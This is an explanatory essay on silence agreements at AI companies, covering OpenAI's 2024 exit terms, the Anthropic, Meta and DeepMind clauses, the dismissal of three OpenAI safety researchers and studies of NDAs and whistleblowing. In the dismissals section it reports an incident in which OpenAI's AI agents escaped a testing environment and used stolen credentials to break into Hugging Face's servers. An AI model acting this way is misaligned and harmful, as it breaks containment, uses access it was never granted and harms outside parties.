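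OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. But even a void agreement could have kept people quiet, because they could only test it by speaking out. Suppose a former employee with $1.2 million in units was 80% sure that her promise was unenforceable. If she expected OpenAI to pursue her, criticising the company would still have cost her $240,000 on average, before legal fees. With seven days to decide whether to sign, she might not have found a lawyer who could check her 80% estimate.

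### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly around the time it would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the release, believing that this meant giving up his vested units.

Kokotajlo has said that the units made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the press reported their value as about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, refusing to sign would have left the family with about $300,000. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. He later explained that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more to them than the equity.

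Kokotajlo faced a harder choice than Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026. Coxon gave up unvested equity, as almost any employee who leaves a start-up early does. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose pay he had already earned rather than promise silence when he left OpenAI.

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, so his refusal may have cost him nothing, but he had to decide without knowing that. Refusing also left him free to confirm in public that OpenAI had asked him to sign and that he had refused, which people who had signed could not safely do. He later signed the June 2024 open letter on employees' right to warn.

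His case shows that the threat did not work on everyone, but not how many people stayed silent because of it. Some of those who signed may never have wanted to criticise OpenAI. The agreement affected those who wanted to criticise the company but could not bring themselves to give up most of their savings to do it.

### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

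Altman posted an apology the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

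The published documents don't contradict the claim that OpenAI never took anyone's vested units. But OpenAI would not have needed to carry out its threat to take them if people complied. Vox also points out that OpenAI could have barred someone from every tender offer and still truthfully said that it had not clawed back their equity.

The claim that Altman did not know about the clauses is harder to accept. The Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 contains the clause that reduces vested units to zero, and all three signatures at the end are his. He signed for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas, and that company also signed for the members under a power of attorney. OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge.

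The signatures prove that Altman approved the agreement, but not that he read page 51, since chief executives sign many long documents on their lawyers' advice. He may also have meant something narrower, for example that he knew equity depended on a release but didn't know his staff were using the release to obtain lifelong silence. But he did not make that distinction in his post, and the cancellation clause was part of an agreement that controlled most of his employees' wealth. A reader can reasonably conclude that he either knew about the clause or had failed to read something important.

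Kwon's signature is on a much shorter document, the 2024 exit letter, in which the requirement to sign within 60 days or lose the units is one plain sentence. OpenAI might have added his signature to a standard letter that he rarely looked at, or "caught" might mean that his team noticed a familiar rule was indefensible. But some people at OpenAI clearly understood the rule and were using it. In spring 2024, its representatives told departing employees that their equity was at risk, and one representative wrote that the company was "just doing things by the book".

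The dispute reached the courts in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure. One of them, Todor Markov, alleged in a declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported one side of the lawsuit. It is good evidence that he did not believe Altman's explanation, but weaker evidence of what Altman knew in 2023. Altman's correspondence with the lawyers who drafted the agreement could show his knowledge much more directly.

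### The withdrawal

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the agreement at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC (2024) obtained. In it, OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would stop enforcing the promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff, and that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

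OpenAI told Vox that it would release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The exception was not obviously necessary, because OpenAI could have released these employees and still kept its own promise. But some of them may have valued that promise and been content to stay bound in return.

The exception for mutual agreements may have mattered more than the number of people it covered suggests. The standard release contained no promise by OpenAI to speak well of anyone, so a person with a mutual agreement had probably negotiated for it. Senior people and those leaving after a serious quarrel were the most likely to have the lawyers and bargaining power to do that. If so, the exception left some of the best-informed potential critics bound by their promise. OpenAI did not say how many people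 the exception covered.

It is also unclear how many others received the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which could mean everyone without a mutual agreement, or fewer. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that nobody had confirmed that all former staff got the message, and suggested that some prominent safety researchers had not. The post offered no direct evidence for this, arguing mainly that anyone still bound by the agreement would be unable to say so.

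*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised a similar doubt, because few former employees had publicly confirmed that they were free to criticise the company. The title refers to a method that some internet companies used when governments could secretly order them to hand over customers' data. A company would state on its website that it had never received such an order, and remove the statement if it received one. Former OpenAI employees could similarly state, while it was true, that no agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI.

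The small number of confirmations is only weak evidence that people were still bound. Many former employees had probably never discussed their contracts in public and had no reason to start. OpenAI would also have found it awkward to enforce these promises after telling the press it was releasing people from them. But a cautious person who had received no memo could not be sure the announcement covered her, and she might have had several million dollars at stake.

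### Who could sell afterwards

The memo protected former employees' ownership of their units but did not guarantee that they could sell them. Piper noted on 22 May that OpenAI had still not promised to let people sell even if they had not signed an exit agreement or had criticised the company.

Tender offers had already favoured people who stayed. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former employees typically sold months after current ones. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid delaying sales by current staff. It dealt separately with people who had joined competitors, because the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer the same information, which had included unpublished details of its deals with Microsoft. That is a sensible reason for separate sales, but it does not justify requiring a promise of silence.

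An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible former employees had been able to sell at the same price in the past, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. If so, the company had not carried out its threat to exclude people from tender offers. But OpenAI could still decide who was "eligible", and someone who could sell only a fifth as much would be at a disadvantage even at the same price.

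Two weeks later OpenAI changed the rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes.

| | Before June 2024 | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sale limit for former staff | $2 million in at least two tender offers, compared with $10 million for current staff | Same as for current staff |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate, direct sales to approved buyers | Same treatment as other former staff |
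| Forced buybacks at fair market value | Allowed whenever the company chose | OpenAI promised not to enforce them |

Some employees had feared that OpenAI could force them to sell their units back for nothing, because they had told the tax authorities that the units had a fair market value of $0 when granted. The value at grant should not have set the price of a buyback years later, and OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell for $0. In any case, its promise not to enforce the clause removed the danger, as long as OpenAI kept that promise.

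Current staff kept one advantage. OpenAI would give them priority if people wanted to sell more stock than investors had agreed to buy. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in a December 2024 tender offer, SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock when $2 billion was eligible for sale. Eligible current employees could each sell up to $10 million. Former employees had the same limit, but OpenAI guaranteed them only $2 million each. If everyone had tried to sell as much as they could, the $400 million of stock left unsold would all have belonged to former employees.

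The new policy covered former employees at rival companies. Goldman notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for the December sale. In August 2025, current and former staff planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025), so former employees as a group still had access to buyers. OpenAI could still have excluded an individual critic, but doing so quietly would have broken its written policy.

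### What former staff still could not say

The memo restored people's right to criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets. Under the exit papers, the confidentiality agreement employees had signed when they joined remained "in full force". The papers defined confidential information to include forecasts, policies, staffing and even the company's "philosophies", as long as the information was private or commercially valuable.

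People who had signed the release probably still could not sue OpenAI over anything that happened before they left. CNBC's account of the memo mentions the promises about criticism and recruitment but not the waiver of legal claims. The argument about consideration is weaker against that waiver, because the equity terms had made it clear that employees should expect one.

OpenAI fired three researchers in autumn 2026, citing the handling of sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers call this a pretext and say OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

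## Limits on speech at AI companies after the 2024 dispute

OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity was unusual, but other AI companies had also made people promise not to criticize them, either in severance agreements or in the contracts they signed when they joined. Some of those promises are still in force. Even where a company has dropped them, its staff have to keep its secrets.

### Severance at Anthropic and Meta

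In July 2024, about two months after Piper published OpenAI's terms, Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June because they conflicted with its mission.

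McCandlish promised people who had already signed non-disparagement agreements that they were free to say so, which some of the agreements had left unclear. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. The company could still offer non-disparagement clauses, but they would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

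Anthropic's exception was narrower than OpenAI's release of its former staff, because it covered only safety. A former employee who had taken Anthropic's severance pay could say that the company tested its models badly, but it was less clear that she could say it treated its staff badly or sold to the wrong customers. Anthropic can also rewrite its policy, as it did when it dropped its promise to unilaterally slow down or stop. An exception written into the employee's contract would protect her better. Still, anyone who refused Anthropic's terms lost only the severance pay and kept her shares.

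Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta's former director of global public policy, published a memoir in March 2025 that made allegations about the company's treatment of teenagers. Meta argued that she had broken the non-disparagement terms of her 2017 severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale.

More than a year and a half later, Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell lecture in London and said that she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. She argued that AI insiders need protection from such contracts because parliaments, the press and the courts are outside the companies, while "the people who know are on the inside". Meta disputes her book and her legal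 case. She was a policy executive who left in 2017, so her agreement is poor evidence of what Meta now asks of its AI researchers. But her case shows that a company may be willing to enforce a promise of silence many years later, even when doing so draws attention to the criticism.

### A lifelong promise at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she knew nothing then about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss the deal at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She says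 that any containing the word "genocide" were removed on the grounds that they broke a policy against aggressive language.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the contract. She stopped work the day after Google announced it, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

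*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori with the researchers who had left AI companies because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to contracts that Google had already signed and newspapers had already described, so a confidentiality agreement alone would have left her free to make most of that criticism.

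But Liguori had also promised not to disparage Google, and the promise had no end date. She told the BBC that she had decided to disregard it, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk that it would sue her was "different". Some press reports call the clause an NDA, a label also used for confidentiality agreements.

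*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause. The Washington Post examined one contract, interviewed two employees and reported the dispute on 3 November. Citing the Post, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had signed the clause as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

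A Google executive then told staff in Britain that the company does not apply the ban to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had also changed its contracts for new recruits, so that the ban now ends when they leave. Google did not change existing staff's contracts, and Radar Digital notes that the number of people bound by the old clause is undisclosed. The protesting employees want Google to remove the clause from those contracts too.

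Google's assurance offers some protection. Suing Liguori after giving it would embarrass Google, and English courts sometimes hold a party to a clear promise not to enforce its rights when someone has relied on it. But a party can often withdraw such a promise for the future with reasonable notice, so someone who leaves DeepMind now and wants to criticise it in 2030 would have to find out whether the assurance still stood. Press accounts of the assurance also differ slightly. Breese wrote that Google "will not enforce" the clause against people who have left, while The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that it "doesn't plan to". The second version would leave Google more room to change its mind.

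If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. One employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have kept it because amending every old contract takes work and lawyers dislike giving up a right for nothing in return. Either way, a cautious former employee would still have a contract forbidding her to criticise Google, and only a reported statement to assure her that she can ignore it.

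Both changes concern only criticism made after someone leaves, so a current researcher who publicly criticises Google could still break her contract. Google points to its internal channels for raising safety concerns. These may well be useful for fixing problems, but they inform managers rather than the public. British law protects some public-interest disclosures whatever the contract says, though not all criticism.

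### Promising on the first day or the last

When Liguori joined Google in 2023 and promised lifelong silence about the company, its published AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those commitments in 2025 and signed the military contract a year later. Her promise therefore covered objections she could not have anticipated when she made it.

Someone who promises silence on her last day has a better idea of what she is giving up than someone who promises it on her first. If Halden offered Petra $100,000 in severance for her silence, she could weigh the money against what she knew about the three bad runs and the missing outside tests. On her first day she would know of nothing to complain about, so she would feel she was giving up nothing by signing.

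A promise made on joining also binds people before they have a reason to refuse it. Daniel Kokotajlo could decline to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, and he broke no promise by criticising the company afterwards. By the time Liguori had a reason to refuse, she had been bound for about three years and could speak only by breaking her contract. Kokotajlo also knew roughly what he stood to lose, while Liguori couldn't know what a court might order her to pay or what her defence would cost.

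| | Anthropic's old severance agreements | OpenAI's exit agreements before the 2024 change | DeepMind's older UK contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the employee promises | On leaving | On leaving | On joining |
| What she loses if she refuses | Severance pay | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | The job |
| What she risks if she later speaks | A legal claim | Vested equity and legal costs | A legal claim |

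Timing affects whether a promise of silence is binding. A recruit who makes the promise when hired gets a job and a salary in return, so the objection that departing OpenAI employees received nothing new for signing mostly doesn't apply.

A promise made on joining a company is in one respect weaker than one made on leaving, because breaking it usually brings no automatic penalty. Google would have to sue Liguori and persuade a judge, whereas OpenAI could leave a former employee out of a tender offer without going to court.

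Companies can also obtain silence more easily from recruits than from departing employees. A departing employee may be angry and hire a lawyer or call a journalist, which is roughly how the public learned about OpenAI's terms. Recruits are usually pleased to have the job, and few would turn it down over one clause in a standard contract. DeepMind's British staff seem to have paid little attention to such clauses in their own contracts until their colleagues resigned.

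### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped enforcing most of its non-disparagement agreements in 2024, but kept its confidentiality agreements. Two years later, it dismissed three members of its safety team, saying they had mishandled information.

The dispute stems from a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

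Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for that outside investigation, and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's internal one. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the letter the three later wrote, Wang coined "pacing", the term used in the July staff letter about slowing AI development.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The next day, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that they were accused of sharing material with an outside AI-safety organisation, among other things. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

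Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. NPR quotes him as saying that the company put nothing in writing and did not tell him what he had said or done wrong, or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said that after a meeting with the head of safety, a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni's account is similar. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. According to the letter, his job included working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific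 concerns in writing.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but the department did not. Her account explains why she could still open the inbox, but it does not settle whether she did so after she stopped needing access, which is presumably what OpenAI objected to.

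OpenAI says all three broke clear rules. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and ABC News quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter. The researchers had asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep working with outside evaluators and protect open discussion.

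Some of these facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed the three and said it did so because of how they handled information. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI itself had brought in METR, so Korbak had not secretly approached an outsider, and any dispute about his conduct must concern what he told METR or how he told it.

It is less clear how far the dismissals concerned METR. OpenAI did not link them to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the problem. The statement to NPR fits what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. It also fits OpenAI's claim that there were other violations, which the two men may not have known about if the company gave them no details.

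Outsiders can't check the most important facts, because they haven't seen the messages to METR alongside the policy they supposedly broke and don't know whether the researchers had permission to send them. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other people who made similar mistakes. If a sales manager who kept access to an old inbox got only a warning, the case that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext would be much stronger. Dismissals in other teams for the same thing would support the company.

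The timing looks bad for OpenAI but can support either side. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, and within about three weeks the company had dismissed the main contact for its best-known outside investigation. But on 1 September The Information had published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model, which the three deny leaking. A company looking for the source of a leak might search many messages and find unrelated breaches that it would otherwise have missed. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it would explain how OpenAI could sincerely believe that its reason had nothing to do with safety.

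Confidentiality also makes it hard for the researchers to defend themselves. Korbak's most convincing defense would be to publish his messages to METR, but these probably contain private details of a security incident, and publishing them could be the kind of breach that OpenAI accuses him of. METR could say whether it received anything unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI is free to publish its own information with the sensitive parts removed, though it may have decent reasons not to, including the former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. As of 9 October, it had not disclosed its specific reasons.

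The 2024 reform may have made it easier for the three researchers to speak out. Within about a week of the first reports, they had published a four-page letter, described their dismissals on social media and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests above safety. Under the old exit agreement, that could have cost them their vested equity. The public therefore heard the researchers' opinion of OpenAI without the evidence needed to judge whether they were right.

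The case also shows how a company can enforce confidentiality against current employees by dismissing them, without going to court or arbitration. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason the law does not forbid. A dismissed researcher can still sue, but she would have to start the case herself after losing her job.

### Why a vague rule deters more speech

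Suppose Petra has worked at Halden for two years, so she still has 20,000 unvested shares worth $1.2 million. She works with an outside evaluator and wants to tell it ten things. Halden forbids her to share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or raw test transcripts without a director's signature. Three of the ten would break that rule, so she withholds them and sends the other seven without worrying.

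Now suppose the rule says only that Petra must not share "sensitive information". Halden's managers would object to the same three messages, but she can't be sure of that. If she thinks each of the other seven has a 5% chance of getting her dismissed, sending one costs her $60,000 on average in lost equity. She will send it only if sending it is worth that much to her. She might send one or two of the seven, although the managers would not have objected to any of them.

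The difference arises because Petra alone suffers the consequences of a mistake, while other people get most of the benefit when she speaks. She can say anything the precise rule allows, but under the vague rule she has to avoid even statements that she thinks are probably allowed. This would be true even if Halden's managers were perfectly fair, as long as she couldn't predict their decisions.

Small risks also add up for people whose job is to talk to outsiders. If each message carries a 0.5% chance of dismissal, and the risks are independent, someone who sends a hundred messages has a 39% chance of losing her job. A vague rule therefore puts the most pressure on employees like Korbak, who had to discuss a sensitive incident with METR as part of his work. They could reduce the risk by sending fewer messages, but the evaluator would then have less information.

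Employees may be punished even for repeating what is already public. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because acknowledging that Grok 3 existed revealed confidential information. Elon Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public. De Kraker resigned instead of deleting the post. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers defined confidential information broadly enough to cause similar disagreements.

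Dismissing someone without explaining why makes a vague rule vaguer. OpenAI's remaining staff knew that all three researchers worked on safety and that two had dealt with an outside investigation. They didn't know what the violations were, so they had to guess which of these facts mattered. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even if she is wrong and the three committed breaches that any company would punish, her former colleagues may still avoid outside evaluators, which is the opposite of what OpenAI says it wants. A short description of each breach, without the secret details, would let staff carry on with everything else.

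There are still reasons to prefer a broad rule. Halden can't list every secret in advance, and a list written in January would miss a way of defeating the model's safeguards that someone discovered in March. A precise rule can also be very strict. A ban on all contact with outsiders would be clear, but it would keep Petra from telling the evaluator anything.

A vague rule may do little harm while staff trust the people who apply it. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI had valued an "open culture", although its confidentiality rules were already broad. If Petra had seen managers forgive honest mistakes for years, she might estimate the risk of sending a harmless message at close to zero. One unexplained dismissal could raise that estimate to 5%, even if Halden's policy stayed the same.

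## How the terms change what people say and what silence shows

An agreement's wording shows what people are barred from saying, but not how much they would have said without it. The best evidence on how much they would have said comes from studies of accounting fraud, employer reviews and news coverage.

### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

A company that overstates its profits has a reason to be generous with stock options, because employees who hold them gain from the inflated share price for as long as nobody exposes the false figures. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 for signs that companies use options in this way. Posner (2016) gives their main figures, which show options granted to ordinary staff as a percentage of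 all the company's shares.

| Companies | Average grant to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after the public found out | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

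Misreporting companies with no whistleblower had granted 78% more stock options than those with one. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet. But they call their evidence "circumstantial", because they couldn't observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, makes the same criticism and calls the evidence puzzling in several respects.

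Other explanations are possible. A fast-growing company might grant more options and also be under more pressure to exaggerate, without any plan to buy silence. Employees with many options might have believed the false accounts, in which case the options affected their judgment rather than their willingness to speak.

Some scholars expect stock to have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes the argument that stopping a fraud early is best for shareholders in the long run, so executives with stock should be more willing to report one. This would apply to Petra only if she thought Halden's problem would come out even if she stayed silent, and would cost more later.

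The study of options therefore offers only suggestive evidence about AI companies. The legal risks also differ. An employee who helps hide accounting fraud may be breaking the law, which gives her a selfish reason to report it. Petra usually breaks no law by keeping quiet about a worrying test, so she has less reason to risk the value of her shares by speaking up.

### Three states narrow the agreements

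The evidence on contracts is stronger, because a few US states changed their rules and the others did not. In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. Studies of these laws use "non-disclosure agreement" for both confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, which employers often combine. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022) examined about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars.

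The same states were also passing other laws against harassment that may have improved workplaces, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Sockin and colleagues therefore compared industries too. About 70% of workers in professional and technical services had signed a non-disclosure agreement, compared with 41% in construction, so the new laws should have affected reviews of professional firms more. The researchers measured how the gap in reviews between such industries changed in the three states, then subtracted the change in the same gap elsewhere.

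They estimated that the laws would lower ratings by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had signed, relative to one where nobody had. In an average industry, where about 60% had signed, ratings would fall by 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Workers wrote about 8% more under "cons" but no more under "pros". Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, from about 1.9% of reviews to 2.3%. The version published in 2026 has slightly larger effects, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

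The lower ratings probably reflect franker reviews rather than worse workplaces, since the laws gave employers a reason to behave better. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited the agreements. News coverage of non-disclosure agreements, which peaked around the time the laws passed, may also have made reviews franker. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect on ratings to this coverage.

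Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ones, so the agreements had apparently helped bad employers seem average. Something similar could happen in AI. If Halden and a careless rival both silence their staff, outsiders can't tell which company is more careful, and Halden gets less credit for its caution. A careful company may therefore benefit from a rule that frees all companies' employees to speak, including its own.

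*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examines how the same three laws affected the business press. It compares companies headquartered in those states with companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws took effect, journalists wrote more articles about companies in the three states, especially negative ones about legal issues, and more often cited employees or anonymous sources. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the negative articles, which suggests that the articles gave investors new information.

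Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news. They had expected this, because the laws freed workers to discuss misconduct but left trade secrets protected. People said more only about the subjects the laws had opened up. A failed safety test at an AI company is usually confidential technical information, and it rarely proves that anyone broke the law. Ending non-disparagement agreements would therefore probably produce more accounts of managers' behavior than of test results.

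The extra coverage came mainly from companies with many employees, perhaps because a large workforce makes it harder to identify a source. An AI safety team may have only a few dozen members, and perhaps three of them know about a particular test. A promise of anonymity would protect those three less than it would protect a warehouse worker with 10,000 colleagues.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, drawing on about 800 news articles per case. In 152 cases, the fraud did not come out through the company's own governance. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

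Employees often learn of a fraud by doing their jobs, while outsiders have to search for it. But of the employees who reported one and whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around a fraud's exposure. If Petra held her full grant and Halden's shares fell that far, she would lose $480,000 before the company did anything to punish her.

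Money can also encourage people to speak. Under a federal law, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so these rewards are more often available in that industry. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and how hierarchical each industry's companies were.

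Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees were more likely to expose fraud at companies where the average employee held more than $6,699 in options, the threshold for the top quarter of companies. The average Anthropic employee held equity worth thousands of times as much in 2026, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI researchers' holdings make them more or less likely to speak up.

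The study covers only frauds that eventually came to light. Nobody can count the ones that employees successfully hid, so we can't use the 17% to work out how many people who knew about a fraud kept quiet. Silence is even harder to measure at AI companies. Accounting fraud tends to leave discrepancies that someone eventually finds, but if Halden releases a dangerous model and is lucky, there may be no accident and nothing for an investigator to find.

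### What a leaver's silence shows

When researchers leave an AI company and say nothing, outsiders may infer that nothing is badly wrong. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the researchers would have been to speak if something were badly wrong.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Halden has a serious safety problem that its departing researchers know about. If they are free to speak, a departing researcher stays silent 40% of the time when the problem exists and 95% of the time when it doesn't, mistakenly raising the alarm the other 5% of the time.

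In a group of 1,000 companies like Halden, each with one departing researcher, the researcher stays silent at 120 of the 300 companies with a problem and at 665 of the 700 without one. Of these 785 silent researchers, 120, or about 15%, left a company with a problem. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to about 15%, so the outsider is right to feel somewhat reassured.

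Suppose instead that every leaver has promised never to criticise the company, and that 95% stay silent if there is a problem and 99% if there isn't. Of the 300 companies with a problem, 285 have a silent leaver, as do 693 of the other 700. The chance of a problem after one silent departure is 285 out of 978, or about 29%, which is so close to the initial 30% that an outsider learns almost nothing from the silence.

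An outsider who doesn't know about the ban will still arrive at 15%, because she assumes that 60% of the people who knew about a problem would speak, when only 5% would. OpenAI's exit agreements exposed outsiders to this error because they required former staff to keep the terms secret. A ban that everyone knew about might have silenced the same people, but outsiders would have known not to treat their silence as reassuring.

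Her error grows as more people leave. The odds of a problem start at 3 to 7, a 30% chance. If leavers are free to speak and decide independently, each silent departure multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and after five the chance of a problem is only 0.6%. Under a ban, each silent departure multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and the chance after five is still 26%.

| What the outsider should assume | Chance of a problem after one silent leaver | After five |
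|---|---|---|
| Everyone is free to speak | 15% | 0.6% |
| A ban covers everyone | 29% | 26% |
| There is a 10% chance of a secret ban covering everyone | 17% | 4.5% |

Even a small suspicion of a secret ban makes a large difference. With a 10% chance of one, the outsider should put the chance of a problem after five silent departures at 4.5%, more than seven times the figure for people she knows are free to speak. Fifteen more silent departures would lower it only to 3.7%, because one ban can silence twenty people as easily as five. If Halden does have a problem, a ban is by far the most likely reason that all twenty kept quiet about it.

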